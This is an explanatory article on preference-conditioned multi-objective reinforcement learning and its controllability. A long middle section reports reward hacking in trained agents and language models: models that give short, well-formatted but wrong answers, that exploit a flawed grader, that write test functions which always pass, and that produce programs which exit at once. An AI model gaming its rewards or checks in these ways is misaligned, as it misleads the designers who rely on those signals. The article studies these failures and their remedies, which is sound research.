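# Controllability of reinforcement learning agents through preference vectors

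## Agents that take preferences as input

A preference-conditioned agent is a reinforcement learning agent that takes as input both observations of its surroundings and a list of weights that set how much each objective counts. A user should be able to change the agent's behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining it. Controllability is the degree to which this works as intended. Such agents come from multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent earns a separate score for each objective instead of one overall score.

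### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. For example, a robot that delivers parcels inside a large building reads its sensors (the state) many times a second and each time sends a command to its motors (the action). The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which learns the driving rules from a reward, a formula supplied by a designer that scores every step. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely.

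Consequences here reach further than the next reward. What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (for the robot, one delivery), usually with later rewards counting a little less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because most episodes involve chance, a policy's return normally means the average over many of them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. Braking before a corner reduces the robot's immediate reward for speed, but it leads to a state with a higher value than crashing into a wall would.

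All of this assumes one number per step, and the robot's owner wants three things: fast deliveries, low energy use and smooth motion. The usual fix is to add the three scores together with fixed weights before training starts. The trained network then embodies that one balance, and an owner who wants another has to train again. (A fixed formula also invites reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the formula while doing worse by the designer's real aim.)

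### From one number to a list

MORL leaves the scores apart. At each step the robot receives a reward vector with three entries, one each for speed, energy saving and smoothness, and a policy's return becomes a vector $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, v_2, v_3)$ as well. The owner's priorities go into a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. Multiplying each return by its weight and adding up gives a single score:

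$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3$$

Turning a vector into one number in this way is called scalarisation. The weighted sum is by far the most common kind, partly because it is convenient. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) explain in *AMOR*, a system for controlling animated characters and robots, that a return is itself a sum, so weighting the rewards at every step gives the same result as weighting the finished return. For any fixed $\mathbf{w}$, the problem therefore reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward.

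The example below illustrates the effect of the weights, ignoring smoothness. It lists hypothetical returns for four delivery robot policies on the two remaining objectives, where higher is better.

| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Score at w = (0.8, 0.2) | Score at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Score at w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Cruise | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
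| Crawl | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.5 | **7.0** |
| Weave | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Weave is a bad policy whatever the owner wants, since Cruise is both faster and thriftier. In the field's terms, Cruise Pareto-dominates Weave: one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Between Sprint, Cruise and Crawl no such verdict is possible. Each gives up something on one objective to gain on the other, and the choice among them is a matter of preference. The return vectors that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, here (9, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 8). The weights then pick a point on the front: Sprint for an owner who cares mostly about speed, Crawl for one who cares mostly about the battery. (Some fronts also contain points that no weighted sum can pick out.)

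Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, has the same structure. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) describes a submarine that moves on a grid and uses one unit of fuel per move. Bigger treasures take more fuel to reach, and every treasure worth going for is a point on the front.

### Training one policy for every weighting

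A preference-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, is a single network that takes the preference weights $\mathbf{w}$ as input alongside the state $s$. Several algorithms can train it, and a common choice is a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a widely used method that collects experience with the current policy, shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update can move it. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses Terekhov and Gulcehre's version, called MOPPO, in the experiments behind its definition of controllability.

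Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn preference vector. For one delivery the robot might get (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for speed, energy and smoothness, and for the next (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Alegre and colleagues draw uniformly from all possible vectors and keep the vector fixed until the episode ends. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid to walk in different styles and uses a distribution that favours lopsided weightings. In both cases, the policy must train on the whole range of vectors because a user may later choose any of them.

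The weights go into two networks, the policy and the value network. The value network predicts the return from a given state and is used only for training. It needs the weights because a robot told to hurry and a robot told to save power will collect different returns from the same position. The simplest way to supply the weights is to append them to the observation, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues do. Terekhov and Gulcehre compared three more elaborate designs and found that none was best overall, since the designs ranked differently in a mining game than on a robot arm.

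As the robot drives, the training program stores every state, action and reward vector together with the current weights. From these records it estimates each action's advantage, which is the return that followed minus the return the value network predicted. MOPPO's value network has one output per objective, so each action has one advantage per objective instead of the single advantage used in ordinary PPO. For example, if the robot accelerates down a corridor where the predicted returns were 6 for speed, 5 for energy and 4 for smoothness, and the returns that follow are 8, 3.5 and 3.5, the advantages are +2, −1.5 and −0.5.

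Before combining the advantages, Terekhov and Gulcehre divide each one by a running estimate of how much that objective's returns vary. Otherwise, an objective with larger rewards can dominate even when the preference vector gives it a small weight. In the Snake game that de las Heras Molins and colleagues use, the penalty for dying is 1 point and the reward for eating another snake's remains is 0.01, so the weights must be very uneven to offset the hundredfold difference. Alegre and colleagues instead choose a fixed scale for each reward in advance.

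The algorithm then takes the weighted sum of the advantages, using the same weights that the policy received in that episode. Leaving out the rescaling for simplicity, the corridor example with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 1.05, so the update makes acceleration more likely. With weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the same advantages give 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.6, and the update makes acceleration less likely. A network that receives the weights as input can learn to accelerate in the first case and hold back in the second, whereas a network without them can only learn whatever does best on average over all the preferences. De las Heras Molins and colleagues train a network without the weights as an example of an agent that nobody can steer.

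The update itself is the usual one from PPO. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, with the weights held the same in both, and let $A$ be the combined advantage. The policy network changes so as to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, an action with a positive advantage earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely, so a single lucky delivery cannot overturn the policy. The value network meanwhile learns to predict each objective's return more closely. Then the program draws new weights and the cycle repeats, many times over. Alegre and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated characters in parallel on one graphics card, and training took about five days for each type of character.

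MOPPO merges the objectives at the advantage stage. Källström and Heintz, in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, merge them earlier, in the reward, so they can use a single-objective algorithm unchanged.

Designers also have to decide what to leave out of the preference vector. A delivery robot with all its weight on energy saving can score very well by standing still. Huang and colleagues avoid this by giving the basic task, walking in the right direction at the right speed, its own fixed weight. Users can adjust only the weights of the five style objectives, such as arm swing and step width. *PCHC* (2026), another system for humanoid robots, also keeps the task reward separate.

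### What the user does afterwards

After training, the network's parameters are fixed, but the user can still change the weights. The owner of the delivery robot might enter (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the morning rush and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when the parcels contain glass. The weights can also change in the middle of a run. De las Heras Molins and colleagues had a trained agent play Tetris for 1,000 steps. For the first 500, they split the weight equally between dropping pieces quickly and clearing several lines at once, and then they put all of it on rotating pieces. The agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short lag, which they attributed to the policy network's built-in memory. This is a single illustrative episode, and Tetris was the game in which their agent followed its weights best.

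Choosing the weights still takes some trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that doubling the reward for a power station's output need not double the output, and the same goes for weights. But each trial is now quick. Alegre and colleagues spent about a day adjusting weights on a physical two-legged robot until it could perform a double pirouette. With a fixed reward, each adjustment would have required another training run of several days.

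### Origins

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, considered agents whose priorities shift over time. Their method stored the policies it had learned, picked a suitable one for each new weight vector and continued to improve it. Later methods made the weights an input. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Castelletti and colleagues with doing this in 2012 for a Q-function, which estimates the return that each action will bring. Friedman and Fontaine also fed the weights to the policy, so that the method could handle continuous actions such as a degree of acceleration. In their test, a particle had to reach a target while trading time against fuel, and as the weight on time rose it generally arrived sooner and burned more fuel. Abels, Roijers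 and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a neural Q-function that took weights as input. To stop it forgetting old preferences, they trained it on every stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with past weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, used good solutions found under one preference to improve the estimates for another, and proved that the idealised form of their update converges.

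### The alternative: one policy per weighting

Instead of one adjustable policy, a designer can train a collection of ordinary ones, each for its own weights, and switch between them. (Names are a hazard here. Yang and colleagues use "single-policy" for methods that solve for one given weighting, while *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for the preference-conditioned kind.)

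Training a separate policy for each weighting requires many policies. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations for three objectives and 8,008 for seven, the number Alegre and colleagues use. At a day per training run, training all 8,008 policies one after another would take nearly 22 years. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that much of this work would also be repetition, because the best policies for two similar weightings often have much in common.

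The count overstates the difficulty, though. Natarajan and Tadepalli's idea was that a few policies may cover infinitely many weightings, just as three policies cover every weighting in the table above. Minecart, a mining game that Abels and colleagues designed as a harder test, has only seven regions of weights with different best policies in its default form, so a small library is practical for a problem like that.

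Specialised policies may also perform better on the preferences they were trained for. Alegre and colleagues found that ordinary PPO with fixed equal weights improved faster than their adjustable version. They expected this because the adjustable policy has a harder task to learn, and they suspect that longer training would narrow the gap. Källström and Heintz report that, in two small grid worlds, a tunable agent could approximate the behaviour of several agents trained on fixed preferences.

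Another advantage of a library is that its owner can measure the return vector of each stored policy beforehand and so knows the result of choosing it. A preference-conditioned policy responds to the weights only to the extent that it has been trained to.

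## Why agents trained on a fixed reward exploit it and need retraining

An agent trained on one fixed reward formula has no weights to adjust, so if its behaviour turns out wrong, the usual remedy is to change the formula and train again. The argument that this will keep happening has five steps:

1. The reward formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.
2. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest on the proxy.
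3. The designer fixes the balance between the formula's terms before seeing the behaviour it produces.
4. The finished policy takes only observations as input, so nobody can change the balance afterwards.
5. Correcting the behaviour therefore takes more training.

Each step is roughly right, but the exceptions affect how much adjustable weights are worth.

### When the proxy and the real aim come apart

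In a boat-racing game, one agent learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention this case and give the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

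$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no pair of policies has this property, the rewards are unhackable. A proxy can be unhackable even if it assigns equal value to some policies that differ in true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

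Such safe simplifications turn out to be very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose actions with some probability, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is indifferent between all policies. The reason is that a return is linear in how often the policy does each thing:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

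Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function defines a direction in the space of possible visit counts in which its return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy that can shift its action probabilities slightly can make that change.

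The delivery robot is a simple example of this. Suppose its owner's true weights for speed and energy saving are (0.8, 0.2), but the designer trains it on (0.5, 0.5). Moving from Sprint to Cruise loses 2 points of speed and gains 4 points of energy saving. This raises the proxy score from 5.5 to 6.5 but lowers the true score from 7.6 to 6.8.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds policies close to a given base policy. Finite sets of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight combinations of rooms, are an exception. But Skalse explains that unhackable pairs exist for finite sets essentially because a tiny change to a reward can leave the ranking of the policies almost intact, and doubts that this is much use in practice.

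The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even when the loss is small and training is unlikely to find the pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this standard, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the designer's starting policy.

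### A wrong balance or a faulty term

Both definitions cover two faults. One is the wrong balance between reward terms that are each reasonable. De las Heras Molins and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward for staying in lane conflicts with its penalty for getting close to an obstacle. The designer wants both terms, but the car may swerve too readily or too late if they are weighted wrongly.

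The other fault is a reward term that the agent can exploit. Suppose the delivery robot's energy meter misses whatever the robot draws from a backup battery. A policy that runs the robot on the backup then gets a perfect energy score without saving any energy. Changing the term's weight can't correct the score, though lowering it weakens the incentive to use the backup. With a fixed reward, both faults lead to retraining, because changing the weights or repairing the meter changes the reward.

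### Fixed weights in recent experiments

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. The prompt is the state, the model's response is the action, and the usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO with no value network. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If there are several rewards, designers commonly add them up with fixed weights before computing the advantage.

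When rewards are added with equal weights, those that vary more have more influence on what the policy learns. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) shows that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, so the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98, and the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

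Researchers trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. On a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model simplified the sentence but left it in English, and still scored 0.99 for readability. This seems to show two faults, since the readability score had too much influence on the reward and also rated a text highly when it contained no Japanese. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained Llama's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Sarashina, a Japanese model, also lost some accuracy but won 66% of its comparisons. Scaling each score by its own spread before adding them raised the win rates to 68.8% for Llama and 76.8% for Sarashina.

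Agents can still exploit rewards that are on comparable scales. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and a controlled length. In one run, the model learned to write short, well-formatted but wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total shows that the format and length rewards together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2.

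When a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with fixed, equal weights on accuracy, format and length, its average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. A DeepSeek model trained with the same weights improved from 8.5% to 15.9%. With Yuan and colleagues' method, which raises the weights of lagging, unstable or stagnant rewards during training, the Qwen model reached 60.7%. But the fixed-weight Qwen model still had a higher plain average of accuracy, format and length, 75.4 against 66.8. Judged by equal weights, it was the better model, and its training counts as hacking only because the designers cared more about accuracy than those weights implied.

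Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) base a definition on that point in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. A combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy scores lower on the combined reward but higher on the true reward. This can happen even if each reward is sound, because the fault lies in the combination.

Li and colleagues' simplest model has a primary reward for correctness, a bonus for brevity and two useful options. In one of their simulations, a shortcut always earns the bonus and is correct 10% of the time, while a serious attempt is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. With equal weights, the shortcut's expected reward is (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55, and the serious attempt's is (0.91 + 0.10)/2 = 0.505. They prove that an idealised GRPO, without sampling noise, then settles on the shortcut from any starting point. That is the better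 option for a designer who values correctness and brevity equally, but if the designer's real weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the shortcut is worth 0.19 and the serious attempt 0.83.

Training with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity from the start may not fix the problem, because GRPO can cancel the effect of the small weight. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the short response an advantage of about 2.6. A bonus of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same advantage, so the small weight has no effect on problems the model cannot yet solve.

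Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two different bonuses. One rewarded responses under 200 tokens (word fragments), which is a reasonable goal. The other imitated a flaw in a grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the share of unseen problems that two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, solved in at least one of four attempts.

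| Training reward | Brevity bonus, 1.7B | Brevity bonus, 4B | Negative-answer bonus, 1.7B | Negative-answer bonus, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Bonus only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

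With equal weights and the brevity bonus, both models ended up writing nine-token guesses. With the negative-answer bonus, nearly all their answers were negative. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected the larger model from the faulty grader but not the smaller one. Across a range of weights on the smaller model, a lower weight only postponed the collapse. Ichihara and colleagues' rescaling also failed, with 0.151 and 0.033 on the smaller model. In a programming version, a bonus for running in under three milliseconds led to programs that exited immediately, and the smaller model's success rate fell from 0.176 to zero.

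The 4B model trained with the brevity bonus scored 0.220, far below the score achieved with a reward for correctness alone but well above its starting score of 0.076. If the true aim is to solve problems and the untrained model is the reference, training improved the model, so this is not the kind of failure that Laidlaw and colleagues' standard is meant to identify.

Changing the formula's form did work. In the last row, only correct answers receive the bonus, so a shortcut earns nothing. This requires one objective to take priority, which suits mathematics better than a delivery robot whose owner wants a balance of speed, economy and smoothness.

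The same pattern appears outside controlled comparisons. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a fixed weighted sum of answer correctness, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to about 19.9%, while the training score rose to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when responses became so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

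Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but it appears earlier in these figures. The figures should also be read with caution, because two later evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap as large as the reported fall. The extra terms were not the only problem, since a run on correctness alone also collapsed after the model began searching excessively. A later run with a plain weighted sum declined without collapsing. Verma got the best results by multiplying the four extra terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows as the answer improves, which is similar to Li and colleagues' solution.

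### Better training finds more exploits

The second step of the argument is only approximate because, as Skalse and colleagues note, reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies instead of finding the highest-scoring behaviour. A flawed reward can therefore look safe because the agent has not found the flaw yet. They describe runs in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

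IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that language models get better at finding shortcuts to reward as they become more capable, even while they genuinely improve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise writes in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in training "becomes harder as models advance". The company is repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, but this helps only models that train after the changes. Correcting even a frontier model therefore takes more training.

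### Ways to limit the damage

Many fixed rewards cause no trouble. Pan and colleagues found no hacking in four of their nine settings, and Li and colleagues' correctness-only runs went well. The evidence therefore shows only that agents may exploit a fixed reward. But a designer cannot easily tell whether they will. The weights that protected one Qwen model from a faulty grader failed on a smaller Qwen model with the same data and the same bonus.

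A designer can also stop training before the true reward falls, if someone measures that reward separately and often enough. In Yuan and colleagues' run, accuracy fell by almost two thirds within five steps, so a check every fifty steps would have missed the point where it began to fall. Stopping early also gives up any real progress that further training would have made.

Another common safeguard penalizes the agent for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model before training. The drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tested this penalty on image generators that had learned to score well on an automatic checker by drawing the requested objects and leaving out the background. The penalty slowed training, but with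 or without it, images at the same reward level had much the same flaws.

A stronger KL penalty suppresses reward hacking but also limits what the model learns. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learning to program could cheat by writing its own test function that always passed, and its cheating rate was 49.8% without any safeguard. A strong enough KL penalty lowered that rate, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction in which the network's parameters may move instead of the distance. They report that this delays shortcuts and preserves more of the model's performance. Keeping a policy close to a decent reference limits how much harm it can do, although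 Skalse's result means that some exploits remain possible.

Adding a reward can also help. When Liang and colleagues trained their image generator on human preferences alongside the automatic checker, the backgrounds came back, and the shortcuts appeared later and were milder. In other experiments, an added reward caused the collapse. The likely explanation is that an added reward helps if the existing shortcut scores badly on it, and hurts if it creates an easier shortcut. An image without a background passes the checker but scores badly on human preferences, whereas a nine-token guess scores perfectly on a brevity bonus. Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early, because they found that long enough training could bring the shortcuts back.

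### What a correction costs

None of these safeguards lets anyone change the balance of a finished policy. The fourth step of the argument holds exactly for a robot controller that takes only sensor readings. Language models are a partial exception because they also read instructions. Verma tried several wordings of the search tool's description on a finished model, and the best one raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Changing the wording takes almost no effort, but the effect is small and doesn't give users a way to adjust the tradeoff between accuracy and the number of searches.

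Retraining can take a lot of computing time. Verma describes leading published work on this kind of language-model training as using dozens of graphics cards for two weeks to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Even two dozen cards would come to 336 card-days for a single choice of weights. The five-day runs of Alegre and colleagues are manageable once but would be tedious to repeat for ten adjustments. Each new policy also needs new checks, because the old results do not carry over. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating any policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

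Fine-tuning an existing policy often takes much less compute than training a new one from scratch. Verma corrected the description of the search tool by resuming a run at step 2,000 and stopping at step 2,650, which added about a third of the training already done. Verma's agent also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If a policy is sound and only its balance between objectives is slightly off, retraining may take little compute.

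A policy that has collapsed is harder to fix. GRPO can reinforce correct answers only if the model still produces some, and Yuan and colleagues point out that these become rare once a shortcut becomes dominant. They used groups of eight responses. If every problem were equally hard, a fall in accuracy from 25.8% to 9% would raise the share of groups with no correct response from about 9% to 47%. Those groups provide no information about how to answer correctly, so the designer may have to return to a version saved before the collapse.

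Fine-tuning also sets only one new balance between objectives at a time, so an owner whose priorities change during the day would need a separate copy of the policy for each balance.

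## What controllability means

One preference-conditioned policy could replace all those copies, but only if changing the weights changes what the agent does. Huang and colleagues call this property steerability and name three ways it can fail. Raising a weight may have little effect on the intended behaviour, disturb other behaviours, or make the robot worse at its basic task. Other researchers use "controllability" to mean avoiding only some of these failures, and a few add a requirement of their own.

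### A formal definition

The formal definition by de las Heras Molins and colleagues starts from a map from weights to returns. For each preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, an evaluator runs the agent for many episodes and records its average returns, $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$. A delivery robot that follows its weights for speed and energy saving might produce the returns of Sprint, Cruise and Crawl:

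$$(0.8, 0.2) \mapsto (9, 2), \quad (0.5, 0.5) \mapsto (7, 6), \quad (0.2, 0.8) \mapsto (3, 8)$$

A quality function $f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})$ then scores how well the returns suit the weights as far as objective $d$ is concerned. Controllability with respect to that objective is the average score over all preference vectors, and the overall figure is the sum over the $D$ objectives:

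$$CO^d = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})\big], \qquad CO = \sum_{d=1}^{D} CO^d$$

The definition does not specify $f$, but it gives two informal conditions. The map should be predictable, meaning that returns depend on the weights in some structured way, and distinguishable, meaning that different preferences lead to measurably different returns. Either condition can hold without the other. A robot that drives at a different speed for every preference vector, with no pattern to the speeds, is distinguishable but not predictable. If its speed return instead rises steadily from 7.000 to 7.002 as the weight increases, the robot is predictable, but the differences are too small for its owner to notice.

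Neither condition specifies a direction, so a robot that slows down steadily as the weight on speed rises satisfies both. The desired direction therefore has to come from $f$, for which de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a rank correlation. It compares the order of the weights with the order of the returns, and is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A strict distinguishability requirement is also too demanding. Sprint is the delivery robot's best policy at any speed weight above two thirds, so a perfect agent would produce identical returns at weights of 0.7 and 0.9.

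### Weak points in the formula

The sum can hide a serious fault. Suppose a robot scores 1 on speed, 1 on energy saving and −1 on smoothness. Its total is 1, the same as for a robot that scores a third on each, yet the first robot drives more jerkily when its owner asks for smoother driving. In the Snake experiment by de las Heras Molins and colleagues, a score of 0.96 for avoiding death outweighs negative scores for both kinds of eating, so the total is slightly positive. They report the three scores separately and leave out the total, which is the sensible way to use their definition. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of resource-allocation problems modelled on running a city, averages rank correlations over all objectives, which can also hide an inverted objective.

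A more technical problem is that $f^d$ takes only one weight vector and one return vector, while a rank correlation needs a set of such pairs, so it can't serve as $f^d$ in the formula as written. A single pair, such as a speed weight of 0.8 and a speed return of 9, doesn't show whether the robot responds to its weights. The formula does work if $f^d$ is allowed to take two pairs. For two weight vectors drawn at random, $f^d$ is then 1 if the higher weight came with the higher return and −1 if it came with the lower one. Ignoring ties, the average over many draws is Kendall's rank correlation. In their experiments, de las Heras Molins and colleagues calculate one correlation per objective from all 30 pairs, so the mismatch doesn't affect their results.

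A robot that goes wrong only when its owner strongly favours one particular objective could still get a good average score across preference vectors. With five objectives and all vectors equally likely, a given objective receives more than half the total weight in only one draw out of sixteen.

The largest gap is the freedom to choose $f$. If $f^d = w_d v_d$, the weight times the return, then the sum over objectives is the average of $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$, or expected utility, a common measure of overall performance. A delivery robot that always cruises, whatever its weights, scores 6.5 on this measure. One that always picks the best of Sprint, Cruise and Crawl scores about 7.2. An agent that nobody can steer therefore gets about 91% of the score of a perfectly steerable one. Only the informal conditions exclude this choice of $f$.

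Rank correlation is a much better choice, but it ignores the size of the differences between returns. De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Kendall's version if returns only have to rise with the weights, and Spearman's if they should also rise in some proportion, because Spearman's takes account of how large the differences in rank are. But both versions use only ranks, so speed returns of 7.000, 7.001 and 7.002 get the same perfect score as returns of 3, 7 and 9. Neither version tests for proportion or shows that an owner could notice the change. In a noisy environment, chance would usually scramble such tiny differences and lower the score. This becomes less likely as evaluators average over more episodes, and in Tetris each return was an average over 2,048 episodes.

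### Five demands

Controllability can be split into separate requirements. The most basic is that raising an objective's weight should raise its return, or at least not lower it. Jiang and colleagues define controllability as this requirement alone. Their ordering score deliberately ignores the size of the response, and they use it alongside other measures that take size into account.

An owner also needs the behaviour to change enough when a weight changes. Huang and colleagues call the size of this change responsiveness, and it depends on the scale chosen. They convert each style reward to a range from 0 to 1, using bounds fixed beforehand. For foot clearance the bounds are 0 and 20 centimetres, so a responsiveness of 0.5 means that the foot would lift about 10 centimetres higher if the weight on foot clearance went from 0 to 1. They compare training methods on this scale but set no minimum.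 It is hard to see how a general minimum could exist, since 10 centimetres of extra clearance is a lot for a robot on a smooth floor but may be too little on a staircase.

Leakage, the effect on the other objectives, should be small, but it can't normally be zero. Weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and where objectives conflict, a gain on one requires a loss on another. The delivery robot can't switch from Cruise to Sprint without using more energy, and none of its other policies reaches that speed with less energy. Huang and colleagues count any change in the other objectives, whether a loss or a gain, as leakage. They divide the average intended change by the average unintended one, so a ratio above 1 means that a weight mainly affects its own objective.

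The agent should also keep doing its task. Huang and colleagues measure how well the humanoid follows its target heading and speed, and how often it falls. After a fall, they count every reward as zero for the rest of the episode, because otherwise the humanoid could score very well on arm swing in the few seconds before it falls.

The last requirement is that returns should be proportional to the weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train language models that read a preference vector at the start of the prompt. They require the average reward vector to be close to the preference vector, so weights of (0.7, 0.3) should produce rewards of about (0.7, 0.3). Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, have the related aim of keeping an agent's behaviour within the region of the Pareto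 front that matches the preference.

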